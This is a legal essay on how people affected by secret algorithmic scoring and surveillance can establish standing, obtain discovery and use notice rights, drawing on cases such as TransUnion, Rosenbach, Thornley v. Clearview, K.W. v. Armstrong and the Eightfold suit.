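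Freedom of Information Act requests are a poor way to find out whether an agency used an AI system on the person asking. The agency may reply that it can "neither confirm nor deny" that it has such records, which lawyers call a Glomar response. When lawyers for Guantánamo prisoners asked whether the NSA had intercepted their communications, the Second Circuit allowed this response in *Wilner v. National Security Agency* (2009). An agency can lose the right to give it if officials have already publicly acknowledged whether the records exist.

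The federal act does not cover private companies, and state public-records laws often protect the software they sell to cities. Texas exempts trade secrets, and a ruling by the Texas Attorney General quotes a definition that could easily cover a scoring model, since it includes any formula that gives a business an advantage over competitors who don't know it.

An independent auditor may see the data that a requester can't. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) cites a state audit that found more than 12,000 erroneous entries in CalGang, California's database of suspected gang members. An audit like this can lead to corrections even if nobody has standing to sue. But as Stewart points out, a rejected applicant can't use an overall finding of bias to contest her own rejection. The finding might still help her under the equal-chance rule, because it suggests that the tool disadvantaged everyone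 in her group.

Leaks and whistleblowers are especially useful when the public does not know that a system exists. They can also give plaintiffs enough detail for a plausible complaint. The Lokken lawsuit followed months of reporting on nH Predict by STAT, a health-news outlet. But a plaintiff can't compel anyone to leak, and employees who leak may lose their jobs or face prosecution.

### A right to test the system

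Stewart argues that people need a way to test a decision before they sue, because an explanation alone does not let them check whether the decision was correct. Stewart draws on 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025, including lawsuits, regulators' investigations and audits. Among those that had ended, people with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93 percent), while people without access succeeded in 1 of 11.

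Stewart warns that access may not have caused plaintiffs' success, because lawyers avoid cases they can't prove and strong cases are more likely to reach discovery. The coding method also produced some of the difference in outcomes. Stewart, who did all the coding, counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and specific claims are more likely to succeed anyway.

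The counts are not consistent either. Another tally gives 13 finished cases without access instead of 11. Stewart also discusses three losing cases as failures despite access but lists them in the database as having no access. Reclassifying those three would change the success rates to 90 percent with access and 1 in 8 without. The gap would still be large, but the rate without access would be based on only eight cases.

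Under the proposal, a person who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She could change details of her application up to 50 times and see each new score, but not the code. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old engineer called Maria scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

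A real applicant did something similar without any special right. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected a woman, who then applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. The company settled the case for $365,000 in 2023.

A test like Maria's would be strong evidence of traceability, because it shows that a different graduation year would have changed the outcome. The test could mislead if Maria changes the year but leaves 25 years of experience on her application, because the model may then be reacting to an impossible career rather than to her age. A company could also program its software to behave better during tests, as carmakers did with emissions, so Stewart proposes surprise audits. The larger limitation is that people could use the right only after an adverse decision in which they knew software had played a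 part.

### When nobody kept a record

Discovery can produce only records that exist. The federal rules require a party to preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit and to hand them over in discovery, but they do not generally require it to create logs. If an employer saved only a final ranking, there may be no record of what the software used to produce it. The employer could rerun the ranking if it had kept the original data and the exact version of the model. If engineers have since updated the model, the new result may not match the old one.

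Stewart would require companies to keep logs for three years, and would presume in the applicant's favor if a company had not kept the version that rejected her. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for AI that federal agencies use in official actions. It would record each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and judges would check whether the agency had audited the system properly. A dossier could show which model the transit agency ran on a given day, but a rider would also need a record of what the model did to her.

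Keeping such records reduces riders' privacy. A log of every scan would let any of the 1,000,000 riders prove that the agency had scanned her, but it would also record all of their movements, even though the system had cleared nearly all of them. A reasonable compromise is to log only the flags and what police did with them, and delete the other scans.

### Fishing and settlements

Opponents of early discovery worry that it lets people sue on a hunch and then search the defendant's files for evidence to support the claim. Justice Souter made this argument in *Twombly*, citing an estimate that discovery can account for 90 percent of a lawsuit's cost when the parties use it actively. He feared that the expense would push companies to settle weak cases. He also doubted that judges could control discovery, because they know less about the evidence than the parties do.

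These are good reasons for caution when plaintiffs want to search seven years of records from several large companies, as they did in *Twombly*. But a transit agency could search its database once to find out whether it had flagged a particular rider. Stewart estimates that about 4 percent of American consumers with credit files dispute them each year, and that each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. If 4 percent of riders asked whether they had been flagged, and each request cost the same to handle, the agency would spend $200,000 to $400,000 on 40,000 searches and find about 200 flagged people.

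A city could afford these searches, but 199 of every 200 would find nothing. Judges could improve the odds by first requiring some outward sign, such as an unexplained police stop. They could also limit the first round of discovery to whether the system had flagged the plaintiff, which would put little pressure on the city to settle.

The pressure increases when plaintiffs ask how a model works or seek evidence for a whole class. In the Lokken case, UnitedHealth said that identifying everyone involved in issuing the denials would mean naming thousands of employees. Judge Elkins limited the request to those who had worked on 300 patients' cases, which suggests that judges can control costs better than Justice Souter expected.

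Discovery is most useful to people like Mobley, who know which system they want to challenge and need to find out how it affected them. It can also help someone who is unsure whether an operator used the system on her, if she has some sign of its use to cite in a complaint, the operator kept a record, and the government can't withhold that record as a secret. It can't help a person who has never heard of the system.

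## Whether a statute can give people the right to sue

A plaintiff depends less on discovery if the law makes the secret scan or record a wrong in itself. A legislature can take three separate steps to help her: impose a duty on the operator, let the affected person enforce it, and define an injury that federal courts will accept.

Some governments require agencies to notify people about AI without giving those people a right to enforce the requirement. North Carolina's framework for its own AI systems directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it states that it creates no enforceable right, as Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. A resident who never receives notice can complain but cannot sue under the framework.

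A private right of action gives a plaintiff a claim, but in federal court she must also have a concrete injury to satisfy Article III. The 6,332 people who lost in *TransUnion* had both a duty owed to them and a right to sue. As Hua (2026) recounts in *How Close Is Close Enough*, the Court said that Congress "may not simply enact an injury into existence." State legislatures face the same limit when a claim under their laws reaches federal court, but they can choose duties whose breach already resembles a harm that courts recognize.

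### A thumbprint at an amusement park

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and its customers wondered who would get their data. The law covers fingerprints, eye scans and face measurements. A company must publish a policy on when it will destroy such data, tell people that it is collecting their data and why, and get their written consent. It may not sell the data. Any person "aggrieved" by a violation can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly.

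Six Flags scanned the thumb of Stacy Rosenbach's 14-year-old son for a season pass without written consent. She did not claim that anyone had stolen or misused the print, so the company argued that he was not aggrieved. The Internet Association, a trade group for technology companies, supported Six Flags in a brief, *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2018), which argued that the law required a real injury beyond the violation.

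The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019). *Illinois Supreme Court Issues Ruling On What “Aggrieved” Means* (Ryan, 2019) quotes the holding that a person "need not allege some actual injury or adverse effect" beyond the violation of her rights. The justices reasoned that the legislature wanted to prevent misuse, and that making people wait for harm would defeat this purpose because nobody can replace a stolen thumbprint.

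### The same law in federal court

*Rosenbach* decided who may sue in Illinois courts. Federal judges still had to decide which violations of the Illinois law were concrete injuries.

In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), Illinois users challenged a tool that suggested whom to tag in photos. Facebook's software took facial measurements, such as the distance between a person's eyes, and stored the result as a face template. The Ninth Circuit held that making a template without consent invades a person's private affairs, because Facebook could then pick her out of hundreds of millions of new photos a day. The users did not have to show that Facebook had given the templates to anyone. Facebook later settled for $650 million.

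The court decided *Patel* two years before *TransUnion*, but its reasoning probably survives, because it compared creating a face template to intrusion, which does not require disclosure to a third party. The 2025 decision about Microsoft's Clarity software makes privacy claims in general harder to bring in the Ninth Circuit. But a face template reveals much more than a record of mouse movements, and it stays useful for years.

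In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, held that a worker had standing to sue under one part of the state's biometric privacy law but not another. She had to give her fingerprint to use vending machines in her employer's cafeteria. She said that the vending company had neither published a policy on destroying the data nor obtained her written consent. The court held that she had no standing to enforce the duty to publish a policy, because the company owed that duty to the public in general. She did have standing to sue over the taking of her fingerprint without informed consent, which the court compared to trespass, a claim that needs no proof of damage.

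Later that year the same court held that a former employee could sue her employer for keeping her biometric data longer than the law allowed. The duty to destroy the data came from the same subsection as the duty to publish a policy, but failing to destroy it affected her own data. A legislature that wants a duty to be enforceable in federal court should therefore write it as one the operator owes to each person whose data it holds.

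### Plaintiffs who deny their own injury

Article III limits only federal courts, so a state court can hear a claim that a federal court would dismiss for lack of standing, even a claim under federal law. Many class actions are large enough to qualify for either court, so the two sides often fight over which one will hear the case.

A defendant can move a case from state to federal court (removal) if the plaintiff could have filed it there. If the federal judge then finds no standing, the judge must ordinarily send the case back (remand) instead of dismissing it. Whoever wants to be in federal court must show that the case belongs there, so a company that removes a case has to argue that it injured the plaintiff, and the plaintiff may argue that it did not. The worker in *Bryant* made this argument, according to Law360's *7th Circ. BIPA Ruling May Alter Section 15a Cases In Illinois* (2020),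 and lost it on the consent claim.

Clearview AI copied billions of photos from social media, extracted face scans from them, and sold access to the database, often to police. Melissa Thornley sued the company in an Illinois court two months after the New York Times exposed it in January 2020. According to the Seventh Circuit's 2021 opinion, *Thornley v. Clearview AI, Inc* (FindLaw), Clearview moved the case to federal court, and Thornley dropped it. She then filed a narrower case in state court that relied only on the ban on selling biometric data. She deliberately defined her class as people who had suffered "no injury" other than the violation itself.

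Clearview removed that case as well and argued that the sale of Thornley's data had injured her. The Seventh Circuit sent the case back to state court. Judge Wood wrote that the ban on sales was a general rule for the market, like a ban on selling eagle feathers, and that Thornley had described no effect on herself. Another plaintiff might have standing if she said the sale had spread her data to more people or taken away her chance to profit from it.

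To use this strategy, Thornley gave up her claim that Clearview had collected her data without consent, which *Bryant* suggests was her strongest. If she claims a real injury later, Clearview can try to remove the case to federal court again. But suing in state court can still be worthwhile. The ACLU sued Clearview separately in an Illinois court, and in 2022 the company agreed to stop selling its face database to most private businesses nationwide.

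Some states are stricter than Illinois. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a California appeals court held that a worker could not sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act over a defective background-check form that had done him no harm. But California also lets residents who pay local taxes sue to stop a local government from spending money illegally, without having to show any special injury. If the city in the transit example were in California, any taxpaying rider who knew about the scanning could probably challenge it in state court, whether or not the system had flagged them.

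### The limit on damages

In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks the biometric law each time it scans someone without consent. An employee who clocked in and out with her fingerprint 250 days a year would make 500 scans, and at $1,000 per scan she could have claimed $500,000 for that year. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion.

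The legislature changed the law on August 2, 2024. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains that repeated scans of the same person by the same method now count as one violation. That employee would therefore get $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. The Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad* on April 1, 2026 that the limit also covers cases that were already pending. The court was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, and Illinois courts may disagree.

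The limit also affects which court hears a case. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* notes that federal judges may have to reassess their jurisdiction. A federal court can generally hear a class action under state law only if more than $5 million is at stake. At $1,000 a person, a class needs more than 5,000 members if each has one claim. When every scan counted as a separate claim, a dozen employees could reach $5 million in a year. More small cases should therefore stay in state court, where plaintiffs don't need to show an injury beyond the violation itself, though the limit means they can win much less than before.

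### Why this does not work against federal agencies

People who want to sue a federal agency have no such alternative in state court, because a state legislature cannot waive the United States' sovereign immunity. Federal law also lets the agency remove the case to federal court, and a remand would not help, because the state court has no power over the agency without Congress's consent.

In the Privacy Act of 1974, Congress consented to some suits against agencies that mishandle personal records, but only in federal court, where Article III applies. The Supreme Court has also read the law's remedies narrowly. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Labor Department had disclosed a man's Social Security number, and the Court held that he could not collect the statutory minimum of $1,000 without proving some actual damages. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), agencies had shared a pilot's HIV status, and the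 Court held that emotional distress did not count as actual damages. Someone whom an agency has secretly scored will rarely be able to prove a financial loss.

Congress could amend the Privacy Act to allow fixed damages without proof of loss. That would override *Doe v. Chao*, but plaintiffs would still have to show a concrete injury.

### License-plate readers in San Jose

People who have standing can still lose on the law. In *SIREN v. San Jose*, two nonprofit groups sued in a California court over the city's network of about 500 license-plate readers, cameras that photograph every passing car. They objected that police could search the stored data without a warrant.

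Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed the case on October 2, 2026. *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) reports that he rejected the claims based on the California constitution's right to privacy and its ban on unreasonable searches. He followed a state appeals court, which had found that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. The groups' lawyers say they will appeal. *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026) argues that the judge ignored U.S. Supreme Court decisions on how much a collection of location data can reveal about a person.

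For opponents of surveillance, losing this way can be worse than losing on standing. A court that finds no standing leaves the question of legality open for the next plaintiff. If a California appeals court affirms El-Hajj's ruling, trial judges across the state will have to follow it.

A statute can also fail to cover the conduct. Clayton Zellmer, who never used Facebook, sued under the Illinois law because Facebook had scanned his face in friends' photos. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against him because Facebook's temporary measurements of non-users could not identify them. The 995,000 riders whom the transit system cleared could face the same objection if the system deletes their scans immediately.

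### The suit against Eightfold

Job applicants are trying to use an older law against AI scores. Eightfold AI sells hiring software to more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued it in a California state court in January 2026. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), they allege that the company secretly scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success," using social media profiles, location data and other information the applicants never submitted. They say employers often discard low-ranked applications before anyone reads them.

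Kistler and Bhaumik argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. If so, Eightfold should have made disclosures and given applicants a way to see and correct their reports. Kistler and Bhaumik do not have to prove that the software discriminated against anyone, so they avoid much of the difficulty Mobley faces in his suit against Workday.

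Eightfold replies that it only makes software, which employers use internally to analyze information applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The dispute therefore depends largely on where the data comes from. A company that adds facts from elsewhere and sells the resulting score looks much more like a credit agency than one whose software sorts résumés for a single employer. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the act, said that a company that does this could be covered. The Trump administration withdrew that guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw reports, but the text of the act did not change.

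Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March and in April asked the judge to dismiss it. On October 1, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the central question as undecided.

By removing the case to federal court, Eightfold took on the burden of showing that the plaintiffs have standing. The plaintiffs have a good argument for standing because employers received their scores. But after *TransUnion*, a judge may ask how being unable to see their reports harmed them. The clearest harm would be one of them losing a job because of an error, but they cannot look for errors in reports that Eightfold will not show them. If the judge finds no injury and sends the case back to state court, Eightfold could cite *Limon* there against the federal claims.

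### Who can enforce AI laws

Gaikwad and colleagues report that the number of state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. The laws below were in force in late 2026.

| Law | Subject | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Companies that collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data | The affected person |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended for AI from 2026 | Discriminatory use of AI by employers | The affected person, after a complaint to a state agency |
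| California's law on companion chatbots | Safety rules for chatbots that simulate relationships | A person who suffers an "injury in fact" |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Personal data | Officials, except that people can sue over data breaches |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Specified harmful uses of AI | The state attorney general |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Bias audits and notice for hiring tools | A city agency |

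The California chatbot law uses the federal phrase "injury in fact," so a plaintiff may gain little by suing in state court. Legislators who want the *Rosenbach* result should leave that phrase out.

New York City shows the weakness of relying on officials to enforce a law. Its hiring law took effect in 2023, but a state audit in December 2025 found enforcement ineffective, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. Mills reports that the agency issued its first real fines only in 2026.

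Older anti-discrimination laws also let people sue over AI. In June 2026, Workday lost another attempt to end Mobley's case, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). According to Mills, the judge also allowed claims under California law over jobs in other states, if the discrimination originated in Workday's California operations. That could let applicants in other states use California law against companies based in California.

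Gaikwad and colleagues write that Congress had not overridden state AI laws as of November 2026. The federal proposals they reviewed concern AI development and exempt state governments' own purchases, so a state law about a city's own scanning system would probably survive them. The federal government has also challenged state laws in court. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI Act, which only the state attorney general could enforce. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reports that a judge suspended enforcement that month at both sides' request. Colorado replaced the act in May, before it took effect.

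### How to write a right to sue

Hua studied more than 570 privacy cases from 2018 to 2024 in which plaintiffs relied on a statutory right to sue. Judges found a concrete injury in 63 percent of cases before *TransUnion* and 57 percent afterward, a small drop. If about half the cases came from each period, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Lawyers may also have stopped bringing their weakest claims to federal court, which would hide part of the decision's effect. Hua found that success also varied with the traditional harm to which plaintiffs compared their injury.

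A legislature can make that comparison easy. It could forbid operators to send a false or damaging score to anyone else, an act that resembles defamation, or to use a secret score against a person without letting her correct it. An operator that breaks either rule has usually caused a harm that a federal court will recognize. But these rules do not help people whose scores are stored but never shared or used. For them, a rule against collecting sensitive data without consent works better, as *Patel* and *Bryant* show.

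Fixed damages spare the plaintiff from proving how much money a hidden score cost her, and they make small claims worth a lawyer's time. Hua notes that scholars call them a "bounty system" for enforcing the law. But they do not create an injury, as *TransUnion* showed.

The amount awarded per person also has to fit the number of people affected. The Illinois law exempts public agencies and their contractors, so it would not cover the transit system. If a new law awarded $1,000 to everyone the system scanned without consent, the city could owe its million riders $1 billion. If the law instead awarded $1,000 to each rider whose flag the agency sent to police, the city would owe at most $5 million, and those riders would have a stronger case in federal court than riders who were only scanned.

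Most of the riders still would not know they had a claim. Rosenbach's son, by contrast, had put his thumb on the scanner, and Thornley sued after reading about Clearview in the press. A third option is to reward people who do know. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue someone who has defrauded the federal government and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15 to 30 percent. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that such a person has standing because the government has in effect assigned part of its claim to that person.

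Under a similar privacy law, an engineer at the company that built the transit system could sue even if it had never scanned her. She would know what the system does, so the circle would not stop her. Rewards are therefore the most promising option for systems the public has never heard of, but they are also the least certain legally. A secret scan may not cost the government money, as fraud does, and the Court has not decided whether the government can assign a claim for a penalty alone. Some justices also doubt that Congress can give private people this much of the President's power to enforce the law. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that reward suits violate the Constitution's rules on appointing officers. A reward would not help against a federal agency, because the plaintiff would be suing the government on the government's own behalf.

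### Suits over violations that did no further harm

Businesses argue that such suits mostly benefit lawyers. In the Facebook settlement, users who filed claims received about $400 each, while their lawyers received $97.5 million. The threat of enormous damages can also force a company to settle a weak case or withdraw a harmless product from a state. Judging by the White Castle estimate, this was a reasonable complaint about the Illinois law before 2024, but it is much weaker now that each person can recover only once.

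Officials can act without these incentives, and sometimes they win more. Texas has had a similar biometric law since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle a suit over face recognition. But Texas did not sue anyone under the law until 2022. Hua points out that attorneys general have limited resources and may pursue only the larger cases.

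Judge Hamilton, who agreed with the result in *Thornley*, made a broader criticism of his own court. He wrote that legislatures create rights to information and consent to prevent worse harms later, and that judges who refuse to hear these cases leave Congress to rely on federal bureaucracies. His point is especially strong for biometric data, because a person whose data is stolen can't replace her face as she could an email address.

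The separation-of-powers argument for requiring harm is also weaker in state court. An Illinois resident who enforces an Illinois law there takes no power from the President, and Illinois voters who dislike the results can ask their legislature to change the law, as it did in 2024. The objection to suits without harm is most persuasive for duties like publishing a data policy that nobody would have read, and least persuasive when a company has secretly taken something a person cannot replace, because she may not discover later misuse in time to sue over it.

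## Whether a duty to notify people solves the problem

People who don't know that software scanned or scored them have no reason to sue. The most direct solution is to require the operator to tell them. Notification laws differ in what the operator must disclose, and each kind of information helps plaintiffs establish a different part of standing.

### Four things a notice can tell someone

If a notice discloses that a system exists, it can help people challenge a system that affects everyone. When the transit agency posts a sign saying that its cameras scan every face, each rider can allege that they scanned hers, so she can show a personal injury if the scan itself counts as one. A sign is far less useful for challenging the secret flags, because a rider who reads that the agency flags suspicious passengers still has only a 1 in 200 chance of being one of them.

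An operator can also notify a particular person that it used the system on them. A letter to each of the 5,000 flagged riders would give them the proof of exposure that the lawyers in *Clapper* lacked. The riders would still have to persuade a court that being flagged is a concrete injury.

A notice that the system affected a decision helps with traceability. A rider whom police stopped can then connect the stop to the flag, even if the officer gave another reason at the time.

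Finally, a notice can help with redressability by giving the reason for the system's result. If the cameras misidentified a rider, an order to correct the record would probably prevent the next stop. If the system flagged her because she travels at three in the morning, that order would change nothing, and she would have to challenge the rule itself.

### Credit denials

American lenders have given reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her how to get them. Federal rules bar the lender from saying only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires lenders, landlords and employers to notify anyone they reject because of a consumer report. The notice must name the agency that supplied the report and explain that the person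 can get a free copy and dispute errors.

These notices help a plaintiff by telling her that a report affected the decision, which company to ask about it, and where to look for a mistake. But a business sends the second kind only if it has used a consumer report as the law defines one. Eightfold denies that its applicant scores meet that definition. If employers agree, they won't notify rejected applicants, who then won't learn that there was a score to dispute.

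A notice also has to reach the person it concerns. Carmen Arroyo spent months trying to find out why her son had failed screening by CoreLogic's software, partly because the landlord's letter about his right to see the file never reached the family.

### Idaho's budget letters

In Idaho, a letter that explained almost nothing was enough to start a successful lawsuit. The state pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities, who might otherwise have to live in institutions. A statistical program calculates each person's annual budget from an assessment of their needs. It starts with a fixed amount and adds or subtracts money for each answer in the assessment. For one woman's 2011 budget, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before making further adjustments.

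In July 2011 the state changed the formula. According to the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the starting amount fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, and the program began counting living situation and stopped counting the need for help with mobility. Many budgets fell that autumn. The complaint, published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), alleged cuts of up to 42 percent and said the state called its methods "secrets." The letters gave each person a new figure without explaining the change.

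Twelve people sued in January 2012. The state argued that they had sued too early, because a lower budget was only a calculation and officials had not yet refused any particular service. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the plaintiffs said they had already lost services. They knew from the letters that the state had applied a calculation to them and what the result was, so they could show an injury and trace it to the state without knowing the formula.

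They then based their claim on the missing reasons. Courthouse News quotes the appeals court's rule that due process requires a notice detailed enough for the person to "prepare a responsive defense." The trial judge had already restored the old budgets until the state could write an adequate letter, and rejected two of its attempts.

The lawsuit also exposed how badly the state had built the program. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho recounted that officials began with 3,512 records and could use only 733. Some of the rest had missing assessments or identification numbers that matched nobody, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The state itself estimated that the program would set too low a budget for up to 15 percent of the 3,600 participants, or about 540 people. Before the state stopped offering manual reviews of contested budgets, employees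 had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed. That figure does not show that most budgets were wrong, because people with bad budgets were probably more likely to ask for a review.

The judge ruled in 2016 that Idaho had violated due process. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, the earlier order had restored about $30 million a year in assistance. In 2023 the two sides were still arguing over the manual for another assessment (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2023).

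Idaho's participants had two advantages that most people lack. They were already receiving benefits, so they could rely on due process, as Houston's teachers could. They could also easily notice a cut to their budgets.

### Travelers on the no-fly list

For years the U.S. government would not tell travelers whether they were on the no-fly list, even after airlines had refused to let them board. Anyone who complained received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were listed. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that this process violated the due-process rights of 13 Americans who could not fly. That October the government told seven of them that they were not on the list.

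Since 2015, citizens and permanent residents denied boarding because of the No Fly List have been able to apply to learn whether they are on it. If they are, they can ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons, though the government can withhold some or all of them. The Ninth Circuit upheld this process in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019).

The change weakens the argument that the government can never safely tell people whether it suspects them. But it applies to people who already had a strong clue, because they had been stopped at an airport. The government still does not tell people whether they are on the larger watchlist from which it draws the no-fly list, and a person on the larger list may notice only that her searches take longer.

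### A license-plate search in Oklahoma

A criminal defendant who learns of a search can ask the judge to exclude the evidence it produced. She does not have to prove an injury to get into court, because prosecutors brought her there. She only has to show that the search violated her own rights, not somebody else's.

In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy near Tulsa, looked up a car with a California plate in Flock, a company's national network of license-plate cameras. According to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026), the search returned more than 50 records of Melisa Kyle's movements over a month. Alaniz stopped her for a traffic violation and said that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking. She refused to let him search the car, so he held her until a police dog arrived. Officers found methamphetamine.

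On October 1 Judge Sara Hill ruled that the Flock search required a warrant and excluded the resulting evidence. She relied on *Chatrie v. United States*, a June 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited police searches of phone location histories. Her ruling does not bind other judges, and nearly every court to consider the question has disagreed with her, including three other federal courts in Oklahoma. Residents of Norfolk, Virginia, lost a civil suit over the city's Flock cameras and have appealed (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*).

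Kyle could challenge the search because Alaniz questioned her about the trips it had revealed. If he had looked up her plate, found nothing interesting and driven away, she would never have known about the search. Motions to exclude evidence let judges rule on secret searches only when police find something and prosecutors use it. Drivers who did nothing wrong therefore depend on defendants like Kyle to challenge these searches.

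### Notices that prosecutors did not send

When the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the *Clapper* plaintiffs lacked standing, it relied on the government's duty to notify criminal defendants. The plaintiffs had argued that if they could not challenge surveillance under Section 702, nobody could. The Court answered that the government must tell a defendant before using evidence "obtained or derived from" such surveillance, and that the defendant could then contest it. The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, had given the justices the same assurance.

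Prosecutors were not notifying defendants of Section 702 surveillance. Agents sometimes used Section 702 to gather enough information for a traditional surveillance order against one person. Prosecutors then told the defendant about the traditional order but not about the earlier surveillance that led to it. The practice came to light after Senator Dianne Feinstein urged renewal of the law in December 2012 and listed cases in which it had helped. Defense lawyers in some of those cases asked whether the government had used Section 702 against their clients.

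The Justice Department changed its policy in 2013, after the Solicitor General learned of the practice and objected. That October it sent its first notice, to Jamshid Muhtorov, who had been arrested in January 2012. By 2023, lawyers who follow the subject had counted only about ten notified defendants. The low number is not surprising, because most of the program's hundreds of thousands of foreign targets a year will never face an American prosecutor. But outsiders cannot tell whether prosecutors are still reading "derived from" too narrowly.

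Even late notices have had an effect. Agron Hasbajrami had pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge and was serving a 15-year sentence when the government told him in 2014 that it had used Section 702. He challenged the surveillance, and in a decision released in January 2025, 12 years after *Clapper*, a federal judge in New York ruled that agents had needed a warrant to search the collected data for his messages. She let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

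Police have also been quiet about face recognition. In 2024 the Washington Post examined more than 1,000 investigations in which police had used it and found that officers often hid this from defendants. In some reports, officers wrote only that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means." Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, learned that they had used face recognition only because a detective remarked during questioning that the computer must have gotten it wrong.

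When police show a witness a photograph matched by face recognition software, the witness may confirm a mistaken match, because software that searches millions of faces will find people who look very much like the suspect. This weakens the argument, which police often make, that a match is only a lead, like an anonymous tip, and that the case rests on what they find afterward. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant details of the system that had identified him. He could ask for them because he already knew that police had used it.

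### Suing over a missing notice

If an operator breaks a duty to notify someone, the doctrine of informational injury sometimes lets that person sue over the breach alone. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the donor lists of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, but the commission had decided that the group did not have to publish them. Chemerinsky (2021), in *What's Standing After TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, explains that the Supreme Court found an injury in the voters' inability to get information that, on their reading of the law, the group had to make public.

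Appeals courts turned this into a two-part test. The Fourth Circuit's *Rise for Animals v. Gary Washington* (2025) quotes the D.C. Circuit's version. The plaintiff must lack information that, as she reads the law, someone has to disclose. She must also suffer the kind of harm Congress wanted the disclosure to prevent.

The privacy group EPIC failed that test in *EPIC v. Department of Commerce* (2019). A 2002 law requires agencies to assess privacy risks before they start certain new collections of personal data and, if practicable, to publish the assessment. EPIC sued because the department had not finished an assessment for the citizenship question it planned to add to the census. The court held that Congress wanted the assessments to make officials think about privacy, not to inform individuals, so the missing assessment had not caused EPIC's members the kind of harm the law addresses.

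This reading makes the duty very hard to enforce. The people whose data the agency collects are the obvious people to object, and publishing an assessment achieves little if nobody is supposed to read it. Legislators can avoid this result by stating that the notice is for the affected person and what she is meant to do with it.

*TransUnion* made standing harder to establish in 2021. The majority said that the plaintiffs had identified no "downstream consequences" from failing to receive information in the proper form. Several appeals courts now require plaintiffs to show such consequences in any suit over missing information. In practice, a plaintiff must show what she would have done with the information and what she lost because she could not do it.

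In two cases from 2022, standing depended on whether the plaintiffs could show that lacking the information harmed them. In *Kelly v. RealPage*, landlords had rejected two people after a screening company supplied reports with false criminal records. The company would not reveal where it got the records. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit found standing because the applicants needed the source to stop the same error from appearing in later reports. In *Campaign Legal Center v. Scott*, civil-rights groups asked Texas for its list of registered voters it suspected were not citizens. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the groups had no standing because they were not on the list and had not shown how going without it harmed them.

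The *RealPage* applicants could describe the consequences because they already knew that the reports were wrong. The test is hardest to meet for the people who most need the notice, such as a flagged voter in Texas who did not know she was on the list and so could not have said how its secrecy had harmed her.

Some judges are more willing to find standing. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit held that a disabled woman could sue a hotel for leaving accessibility information off its website, even though she had no plans to stay there. The Supreme Court took up her suit against a different hotel but dismissed it as moot that December, so the disagreement remains.

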